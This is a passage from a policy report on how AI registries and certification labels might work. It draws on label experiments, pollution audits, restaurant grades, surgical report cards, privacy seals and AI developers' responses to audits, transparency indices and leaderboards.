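The labels did make these interviewees pay more attention to energy use, which they had hardly brought up when describing what they needed from AI. A registry's choice of what to display might similarly influence buyers, even if its grades are hard to interpret. Nearly half of the interviewees also raised concerns about the issuer, for example that someone might bribe or trick it.

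People can respond strongly to a grade without knowing how it was worked out. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. She described the seven criteria behind the lights but not the thresholds or how the criteria combined into one colour. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose clearly from red to yellow to green. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the colours, in both directions.

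### Missing labels

Unlabelled products in Pfeuffer's experiment got about the same ratings as products with a yellow light. This matters for voluntary registries because unraveling depends on buyers assuming the worst about a developer that stays silent. If buyers instead assume that an unlisted product is average, a developer expecting a red light does better by staying off the list.

De Almeida and colleagues found some penalty for a missing label. In their third experiment, everyone rated two systems, and half of the participants saw a label on one of them. That half rated the unlabelled system 3.9 out of 7 for competence and reliability, compared with 4.2 from people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was also 0.3 points lower. All participants read that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label, which buyers in a real market would often have to find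 out for themselves.

A penalty of this size might persuade a developer with a good product to apply for a label. It seems too small to expose bad products, and it would also affect safe systems whose developers could not afford an assessment or were still waiting for one.

### Good systems and bad ones

Most of these experiments cannot show whether labels raise trust where it is deserved, because the AI systems were imaginary and had no actual quality to compare with people's trust. MyJob, for example, was the same with and without its label. A false label would presumably have persuaded people just as well, as long as they believed it.

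In a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and three colleagues, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestation. According to the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, *Certified But Imperfect*, certification increased trust and made people less vigilant before they used the system. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of expectations than an uncertified one, and this reduced trust. Certification also helped users of an unreliable system follow its correct advice.

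If this pattern holds elsewhere, a label gives a bad product only a temporary advantage when users can see its mistakes. The advantage could last much longer when mistakes stay hidden, as they often do with hiring software.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a market. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions, about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned real money for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group.

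Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a badge with each system's accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems but also for a third of the bad ones. The badge resembled a real test that some poor products pass, and its value depended on how many systems were bad. When three of the ten systems were bad, seven good ones and one bad one had a high score, so a system with a high score had an 88 percent chance of being good. That chance fell to 67 percent with six bad systems and 25 percent with nine.

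The badges led people to choose better systems, but not to use AI more often. Over ten decisions, with a maximum of 300 coins, participants with badges earned 36 coins more than those without when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. People in that last group would on average have done better by ignoring the AI, yet they kept handing decisions to it.

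A separate group of 30 people, who also faced nine bad systems, saw both the accuracy score and the quality of each system's training data. With both, they could identify the one good system with certainty. They reliably chose it when they used AI, but they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions and so earned about a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain why they didn't delegate more.

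This is fairly encouraging for a registry that publishes informative test results. Developers have a reason to improve if buyers move from bad products to good ones, even when total use of AI stays the same. But the badges were accuracy scores rather than certificates, the experimenters guaranteed how informative they were, and developers had no chance to game them.

### Trust is not a purchase

Survey ratings of trust in an AI don't measure whether people would buy it. Pfeuffer came somewhat closer to this by asking how much more, in percent, people would pay for a product with a better light. The amounts rose with the gap between the two grades, but participants didn't have to pay them.

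An earlier study is a reason to be careful with such answers. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) showed 102 people data security and privacy labels, either as text or as coloured lights. The text labels produced more trust, but people said they would pay more for products with the coloured ones, so the better choice for a developer depends on which survey question it relies on. Sales data for labelled products in other industries are better evidence of what people actually buy.

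None of these experiments studied people who buy software for a company or a public agency. Such buyers may have experts who can read a technical report, so a simple label might matter less to them. But it might matter more if an official can cite a certificate to defend a purchase that goes wrong.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The label experiments measured how users respond to a certificate, but not whether developers made better products. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether producers improved, though for factories rather than AI, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

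The researchers worked with the regulator for two years. They divided plants at random into a group that kept the old system and a group for which they changed four things:

1. Each plant received an auditor at random and could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income from an audit no longer depended on pleasing the plant.
3. Independent staff went back to some plants and repeated the measurements. An auditor who invented a reading now ran a real risk of discovery.
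4. In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers judged by comparing their reports with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were often above it. The cluster of results just below the limit was mostly due to false reporting, although such a cluster can also form when companies improve only as much as they need to pass.

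Auditors under the new system were much less likely to report compliance falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The drop in pollution matters more for a registry because it shows that better auditing can change what the audited company does. A plausible explanation is that a favorable report had been cheaper than cleaner equipment. Once plants could no longer count on such a report, some had to cut emissions or face action from the regulator.

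The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants under the new system got them all together. Repeat measurements alone might have made auditors report honestly, even if plants had continued to choose and pay them. Random assignment might also have been enough without any bonus. The bonus began later than the other changes, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of the new system. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes would have needed many more plants.

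Adopting central payment without the repeat measurements to save money would remove one reason for auditors to lie but leave lies hard to detect. An auditor might still accept a bribe or skip the measurement.

### From factories to AI

AI assessment has the same conflict of interest, since developers commonly choose and pay their assessors, and proposals to pool the payment of assessors aim to address it. The repeat measurements are harder to copy because AI assessors often disagree about what to measure, whereas two teams can sample the same chimney with a standard method and compare the result with a legal limit.

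Chance makes this worse. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 5 percent of questions, and two honest assessors each ask it 100 different questions. One could plausibly find three harmful answers and the other eight. A bonus for matching the second result would reward luck, and might teach assessors to run whatever test they expect the checker to run. Larger tests would help. Keeping a copy of the version assessed and the questions used would also help, because the developer may update the system before the second assessor tests it.

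Random assignment also needs enough assessors. If only three firms can evaluate the most advanced models, each would be assigned to a given developer about a third of the time and would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, especially if the firm also sells the developer other services. AI assessors may also depend on the developer for access to internal records, whereas an inspector with the right equipment and legal authority can measure emissions from a factory's chimney without much help from the factory.

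The last difference is that the law required the plants in Gujarat to undergo an audit, and a regulator received the results. A developer seeking a voluntary certificate could withdraw its application if it were randomly assigned a strict assessor. The Gujarat reforms therefore seem most promising for compulsory assessments of systems with established tests and several capable assessors. Face recognition systems come closer to meeting these conditions than large general-purpose models do.

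## What happened when other industries published grades and certificates

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years and most of the label experiments took a single sitting, but other industries have published grades and certificates for decades. Economists have studied the effects of introducing these schemes and of changing their rules. Although none of this evidence concerns AI, the schemes cover most of the arrangements an AI registry might use, from unannounced government inspections to private certifiers that depend on fees from the companies they certify.

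### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window from January 1998. County inspectors had already been scoring restaurants out of 100 for years. Under the new rule they also issued a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79 and the bare score for anything lower. The case therefore comes close to separating the effect of publishing grades from the effect of inspection.

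Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of individual restaurants' revenue. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the period, but two changes to the county's scoring rules accounted for about 10 points of the increase. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, to the compulsory display of grades.

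Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not react to changes in its hygiene score, apparently because diners cared about hygiene but had no way to see it. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by only 0.7 percent at restaurants with a B and fell by 1 percent at those with a C.

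Some cities within the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there did not have to display their grade cards. Their scores still rose by 3.25 points. This looks like unraveling, in which buyers infer that sellers who disclose nothing are the worst, but Jin and Leslie are cautious about that explanation because owners may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. The revenue figures also fit unraveling poorly, since where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B, a C or no card did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners thought a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. Pfeuffer's participants were similarly lenient in judging fridges without a label.

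Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant hygiene grades in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade posted online. It also found signs of "countersignaling", where a seller with a good reputation stays silent because it has nothing to prove. If well-known AI developers behaved the same way, a voluntary registry could lack some of the best systems as well as the worst.

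Where people see a grade also affects how they respond to it. San Francisco worked with Yelp, a restaurant review website, to show official hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A pop-up warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and a restaurant that had received one warning became less likely to receive another. That drop in repeat warnings is the most relevant result for a registry because it suggests that some owners improved their hygiene.

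### The disputed effect on health

Higher restaurant scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Using a fuller statistical model, they estimated that compulsory grades reduced these admissions by 20 percent.

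This became one of the best-known results on public disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates the paper identified. It also reports a serious problem with that finding.

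The original data began in 1995. Ho and his colleagues went back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California, peaking around 1994. The main source appeared to be eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers tightened their safety practices, and illness fell across the region for several years, including the year Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in 1998, about twice the drop in Los Angeles.

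Ho and his colleagues then applied the original method to the Southern California counties outside Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. It showed the same health benefit there, although none of them had changed its policy. The original model had also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food poisoning followed the same trend as those for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers and appendicitis. When the researchers dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

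Jin and Leslie replied in the same issue of the journal. They still find a marked decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accept that the decline is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well.

That seems unlikely, for reasons given in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019). Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have started in Los Angeles and built up gradually. Instead, the original method detects a benefit in the first quarter of 1998, and it is the same size throughout the region. The outbreak is a much simpler explanation.

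Ho and his colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. So the cards probably changed where people ate and gave restaurants a reason to seek better scores, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is weak.

### Why so many restaurants score exactly 90

After Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought the more plausible explanation was that inspectors sometimes ignored a violation to keep a restaurant from scoring 89, though restaurants might have cleaned up just enough to earn an A.

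A later rule change made it possible to test this. Los Angeles inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points for some violations, depending on how severe they consider them. In 2017 the county added a further 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. Suppose a restaurant has already lost 5 points, 4 of them for one severe violation, and the inspector finds a second violation that could count as minor or severe. Under the old rule the restaurant would get 93 or 91, an A in both cases. Under the new rule it gets 93 if the inspector calls the violation minor and 88, a B, if she calls it severe, so her choice now decides the grade.

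The county's new rule was meant to punish severe violations more heavily, but some inspectors responded by recording fewer of them. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) compared inspections where the rule put the grade at stake with similar ones where it did not. Inspectors were 46 percent more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the grade depended on it.

The inspectors most inclined to choose a smaller deduction to preserve an A seemed to be stricter in general. Others often chose the smaller deduction whether or not it affected the grade. A registry that dismissed assessors because their scores clustered suspiciously just above a grade cutoff might therefore lose some of its more careful ones.

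San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947, and *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that almost all of them had an A. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. 703 restaurants scored 90, the lowest score for an A, while only two scored 89. A restaurant that missed an A could pay $142 an hour for another inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that scored below 90 had an A within a day. Cleaning quickly before a scheduled inspection can raise a restaurant's grade, but it probably does little to prevent food poisoning a month later.

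The county's restaurant grades were almost always the same, but the inspectors' underlying scores were informative. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80 percent chance of doing so again at its next inspection, compared with 47 percent for one that scored lower.

Regulators can also inflate grades openly by lowering the score required. Louisville, Kentucky, required restaurants to score 93 points for an A until the end of 2010, then 90, and from September 2011 only 85. A restaurant that kept scoring 86 would have gained an A that year without improving.

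New York City's restaurant grades, introduced in 2010, varied a good deal, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its score in the next. Ho attributes this to complicated inspection criteria, which different inspectors applied differently. He found that grading had no discernible effect on food poisoning and led inspectors to spend more of their time settling the grades of lower-risk restaurants and less on the dangerous ones. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) is more favorable to the city's system, reporting better compliance with food-safety rules, though no clear gain in revenue.

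Ho recommends simplifying what inspectors have to judge and publishing the full inspection data alongside the letter grades. Diners would still look only at the letter, but Ho expects journalists, researchers and companies to use the data to check how well the inspections work. His own study depended on this kind of data.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Surgeons have more control over what they are graded on than restaurants do, because they can often decide whom to operate on. In December 1990 New York State began to publish hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which carries blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that hospitals that took difficult cases would not look worse than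 they were.

Such an adjustment covers only what appears in the records, and a surgeon knows more. Two patients may both have "diabetes" on their charts even though one case is far more severe.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients who look alike on paper. Eighty have a 2 percent risk of dying, and the other twenty, whom only the surgeon can identify, have a 10 percent risk, so on average 3.6 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns the twenty away, the published death rate falls from 3.6 to 2 percent. But if those twenty face a 20 percent risk without the operation, average deaths among the original 100 rise from 3.6 to 5.6.

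In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect in national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons chose their bypass patients, so death rates among those patients could not reveal it. The researchers therefore also followed everyone in the data who went to hospital with a heart attack, because report cards should hardly affect how many people have this emergency or how sick they are. They compared the trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

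After the report cards were published, surgeons did more bypass operations but shifted them from sicker to healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals instead gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict this result.

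The cards also did some good. The US National Bureau of Economic Research reports in *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, its summary of the study, that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Doctors' survey answers are consistent with this finding. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

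Other researchers had concluded that New York's cards greatly improved care. Most of them looked only at patients who had the operation, so their results could reflect the selection of patients rather than better surgery. But the more pessimistic conclusion also has weaknesses. It depends on the assumption that heart care in New York and Pennsylvania did not diverge from care elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the cards. It also covers only the first few years, and retraining surgeons or reorganising a hospital takes time. Dranove and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some hospitals took steps to improve.

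### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

State governments compiled the surgical report cards, but private certifiers ran the online privacy seals that became common around 2000. TRUSTe, the best known certifier, charged websites for certification and let them display its seal.

*Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, an earlier account by Edelman, covers more than 500,000 leading websites and reports that 5.4 percent of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal, which was supposed to raise confidence.

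Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each online form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived there. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The likely explanation is that the seal was easy to get and worth most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes a certifier that rarely found fault with its customers. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a website to change anything. One company it certified made advertising software known to install itself without permission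 and to reinstall itself when users removed it.

The gap between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it is not simply a result of certified sites being larger and having more forms and downloads that could go wrong. But the comparison does not show that a seal made any website behave worse.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, while its own programme erred towards calling them trustworthy. The reply has some merit, since Edelman acknowledges that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but few people who saw the seal would have known that. TRUSTe also said that two of the four companies Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had been on its customer list because of a database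 error. Anyone who used the list to check that company's seal would therefore have got the wrong answer.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe for skipping yearly reviews of websites it had certified. This failure was separate from the one Edelman measured, but a certifier that skips reviews is unlikely to notice when a website it approved gets worse.

The websites' payments to the certifier do not fully explain the result. BBBOnline, a rival seal, also depended on the companies it certified, but its requirements were somewhat stricter. Edelman found that it was a positive but limited sign of trustworthiness.

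### Appliances and cars

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is far better known than any privacy seal, and it was a model for the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for connected devices. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star by applying for the label with invented companies and products. The programme certified invented products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It had relied heavily on manufacturers' own statements, and afterwards it began to require independent certification.

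The test exposed a weakness in the programme but could not show how many real manufacturers had exploited it. Still, it was inexpensive and its result was hard to dispute. Any registry that accepts self-declarations could commission a similar test, using a fictitious AI system and plausible documents.

Even when testing is independent, companies have an incentive to stop at the pass mark. Sébastien Houde's research on refrigerators found that models clustered just above the Energy Star threshold. This is less suspicious than the cluster of restaurant scores at 90, because a manufacturer can design a fridge to use a particular amount of electricity. Fridges improved to reach the threshold do use less electricity, but the programme has to raise the threshold from time to time to keep products improving.

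European carmakers measured fuel use and carbon emissions accurately but under artificial conditions, in a laboratory with a driving pattern they knew in advance. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee reported in 2021 that the gap between these results and performance on the road had grown sharply as more came to depend on the official figures. Carmakers could improve a car's rating by preparing it for the test, which was cheaper than making it more efficient.

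In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers often gained overall when carmakers gamed the test, because carmakers saved money and passed some of the savings on in lower prices. The harm fell largely on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Buyers therefore may not be relied on to police a test that mainly protects other people.

### What separated the better schemes

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate any one feature, but a few comparisons are informative.

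Businesses that knew about a check in advance could more easily get a good result that did not reflect their usual quality. Routine inspections in Los Angeles came at random times, so a restaurant that wanted a high score had to be reasonably clean every day. San Diego's repeat inspections and the European car test gave restaurants and carmakers time to prepare. For AI, the equivalent of a random visit would be to test the version customers are using, on a date the developer does not know.

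Buyers reacted only when grades were easy to see. Los Angeles had inspected restaurants for years, but hygiene began to affect their revenue only once grades were posted in the window. Visibility also makes a good grade worth more, which makes gaming more tempting. The spike in inspection scores at 90, the minimum for an A, appeared only after the grade cards did. A regulator who makes a list more prominent should expect to spend more on checking it.

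The surgical report cards went wrong because surgeons could influence which cases counted. Better risk adjustment would have helped somewhat, but Dranove and colleagues' method suggests a stronger remedy, measuring outcomes for everyone who might have needed the operation. A register of hiring software could likewise cover all the applicants an employer received. A developer that chose the sample could leave out applicants with unusual careers, whom the software may handle worst.

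The restaurant cases show that financially independent inspectors can still grade leniently, though their independence seems valuable. San Diego restaurants could not switch to a more lenient inspector, yet nearly all of them got an A. Sympathy, pressure of work or a wish to avoid an argument can also make inspectors lenient. Publishing exact scores would reduce the temptation, because raising an 89 to a 90 would then improve the published result by one point instead of a whole grade. This would work best on a compulsory list, where exact scores cannot deter firms from applying.

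### How far the comparison reaches AI

The largest obstacle to finding out whether an AI registry works is the lack of records of harm. Hospitals record why they admit patients, and doctors and laboratories in California must report salmonella. Even with these records, a study that began a year too late attributed a fall in illness to a grade when it was due to the end of an outbreak. There is no comparable count of people whom AI systems have wrongly rejected, misdiagnosed or misled. To learn whether its registry works, a government would need to start collecting such data several years before the registry opens.

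Another difficulty is that an AI registry may have too few scores to show a pattern. The cluster at 90 in San Diego is obvious because thousands of restaurants have scores. If a registry covered only the handful of companies that make the most advanced models, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether assessors were rounding up. Looking for clusters would work better in large categories, such as medical devices or hiring tools.

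Diners can also easily switch restaurants when they see a bad grade. A company that has built its products on one AI model may need months to change to another, so its response to a poor listing would probably be slower and weaker than the 5.7 percent effect in Los Angeles.

A public chatbot could be easier to test unannounced than a restaurant, because anyone can open an ordinary account and question it without telling the developer. Software inside a bank or an employer could be harder, since an assessor can't reach it unless the law gives them access. New York's experience suggests that long, complicated criteria would make a test's scores less reliable, whether or not the test is announced.

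Restaurants in Los Angeles could not refuse an inspection. In that respect, a voluntary AI certificate is more like TRUSTe's seal, which websites chose to apply for, than a restaurant grade card.

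## How AI developers responded to published test results and rankings

Universities, non-profit groups and companies produce most published test results and rankings of AI systems, so no law requires developers to display them, whereas restaurants in Los Angeles must display theirs. These private lists are the best evidence of how developers react. Official bodies publish fewer results, but the US standards institute NIST has taken more care than the private publishers to prevent gaming.

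### An audit that named three companies

*Gender Shades*, a private audit published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It ran products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. The products rarely misclassified lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women. The companies had not requested or paid for the audit, whereas employers commission their own hiring audits under New York City's rules.

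*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. IBM improved least for darker-skinned women and still misclassified about one in six.

The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent, similar to the rates the first audit had found a year earlier for the companies it named. Amazon and Kairos could have read that audit, so public knowledge of the problem was apparently not enough to make every company fix it, and being named probably made a difference.

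The comparison is suggestive but not randomised. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to audit, and those companies may have differed from Amazon and Kairos in other ways, such as how much they were already spending on the problem. Amazon and Kairos also have no 2017 scores, so nobody can tell how much their products had improved without an audit. A randomised study would test, for example, fifty products, publish the results of a random half by name, and test all fifty again a year later.

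The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so companies could have gamed it. Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing that sound like real improvements, but a company could still have improved its results more on official portraits of politicians than on ordinary photographs.

Some companies later did more than fix errors. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon paused police use of its product for a year. The audits may have contributed, but both announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it is hard to say how much.

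### Disclosure scores that rose and fell

Gender Shades measured a product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another private project, measures how much companies disclose about the large AI models they build. A team of academic researchers awards up to 100 points, one for each type of information, such as the size of the training data or the energy that training consumed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives encouraging developers to share more as one of the project's aims. There have been three editions:

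| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports; the team compiled 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 to 58 in seven months, with improvements in every area it covers. New entrants don't explain the rise, because all eight companies in both editions improved. Their average gain was 19 points, although AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI only 1.

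The change of method explains much more. In 2024 a company could earn a point by disclosing information in its report that it had never published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies did this for 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. This was a real change in conduct, because the reports were public, but some of the new disclosures were easy to make. For instance, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

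Average scores then lost most of their early gains, partly because the criteria became stricter. Stanford University (2025) cautioned readers to consider the new criteria when comparing scores. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Under the old criteria, a developer could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. An average of 41 under the stricter criteria might therefore represent more openness than 37 did in 2023.

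Participation also fell. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, but only 7 submitted reports, half as many as the year before. The team compiled its own reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score, although Microsoft had taken part in 2024. One company said its team was too busy. Scoring companies without their cooperation helps stop them from avoiding a low score by declining, but it probably underestimates how open they would have been if they had taken part.

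There is some evidence of backsliding that does not depend on the new criteria. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta submitted a report in both years, so a missing report cannot explain its 29-point drop. Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

Each company received a draft score and could correct it or disclose more, after which scores rose by 9.7 points on average. Some of this increase came from clearing up misunderstandings, but Wan and colleagues also report that the index led some companies to publish how they protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose this. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to take such precautions had published nothing about them by the end of 2024.

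Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a very high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers because they stand to lose more from a bad product. But the ranking covers only 13 companies, so differences in management could explain the pattern just as well.

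A high transparency score does not mean a model is safe. Companies seem more willing to publish results that help them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which a buyer would need to know to tell ability from memorisation.

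Another private ranking, the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers safety practices more directly. No company received more than a C+ in the July 2026 index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Low grades therefore did not keep these companies to their commitments, though the companies might have weakened them further if there had been no grading.

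The Transparency Index may have had more influence through legislation. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which are binding on developers, unlike the privately run Index.

### Choosing which score to publish

Companies have a stronger commercial reason to care about ability rankings. One of the most popular is Chatbot Arena, a privately run leaderboard where members of the public ask a question and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how these votes contribute to each model's score.

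The scores work like chess ratings. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the expected chance that voters prefer A is 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time. The statistical method behind the ratings assumes that the results are an unbiased sample.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Chatbot Arena's policy skewed its rankings by letting a small group of developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

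Luck alone can produce part of such a gain. If a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points away from the model's true strength, the best of the ten will on average score 15 points too high. The paper's researchers tried something similar on the real leaderboard and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when its versions were identical or nearly identical.

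LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejected much of the criticism. It replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that the simulations wrongly treated a developer's choice of its best model as a distortion. It also pointed out that the public keeps voting after a model is released. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

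LMArena's reply is partly persuasive. If ten versions really differ in quality, releasing the best one benefits users, and its higher score is partly deserved. Later votes should also reduce the effect of early luck on the score. But a model gets most of its publicity at launch, when luck matters most. Companies that can run many private tests also learn more about what voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become too closely adapted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

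In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and updated its rules to emphasise fair and reproducible evaluation. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena also agreed to revise how it chooses which models to show to voters. It did not accept the proposal to publish every private score, arguing that the public could not use, and so could not check, unreleased models.

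That does not solve the main problem of selective publication. An official registry that recorded every attempt would avoid it. The registry would also need to identify the exact version it tested, because otherwise a developer could get one model listed and sell another.

### Official tests of face recognition

NIST's face recognition evaluation, an official programme, has stricter rules for submission and publication. Each developer gives NIST a working copy of its software, built to a standard interface. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developer never sees, including visa photographs and police mugshots. NIST limits how often each developer can submit and publishes the results under the developer's name. Developers can join at any time, so the list stays current without a new competition each year.

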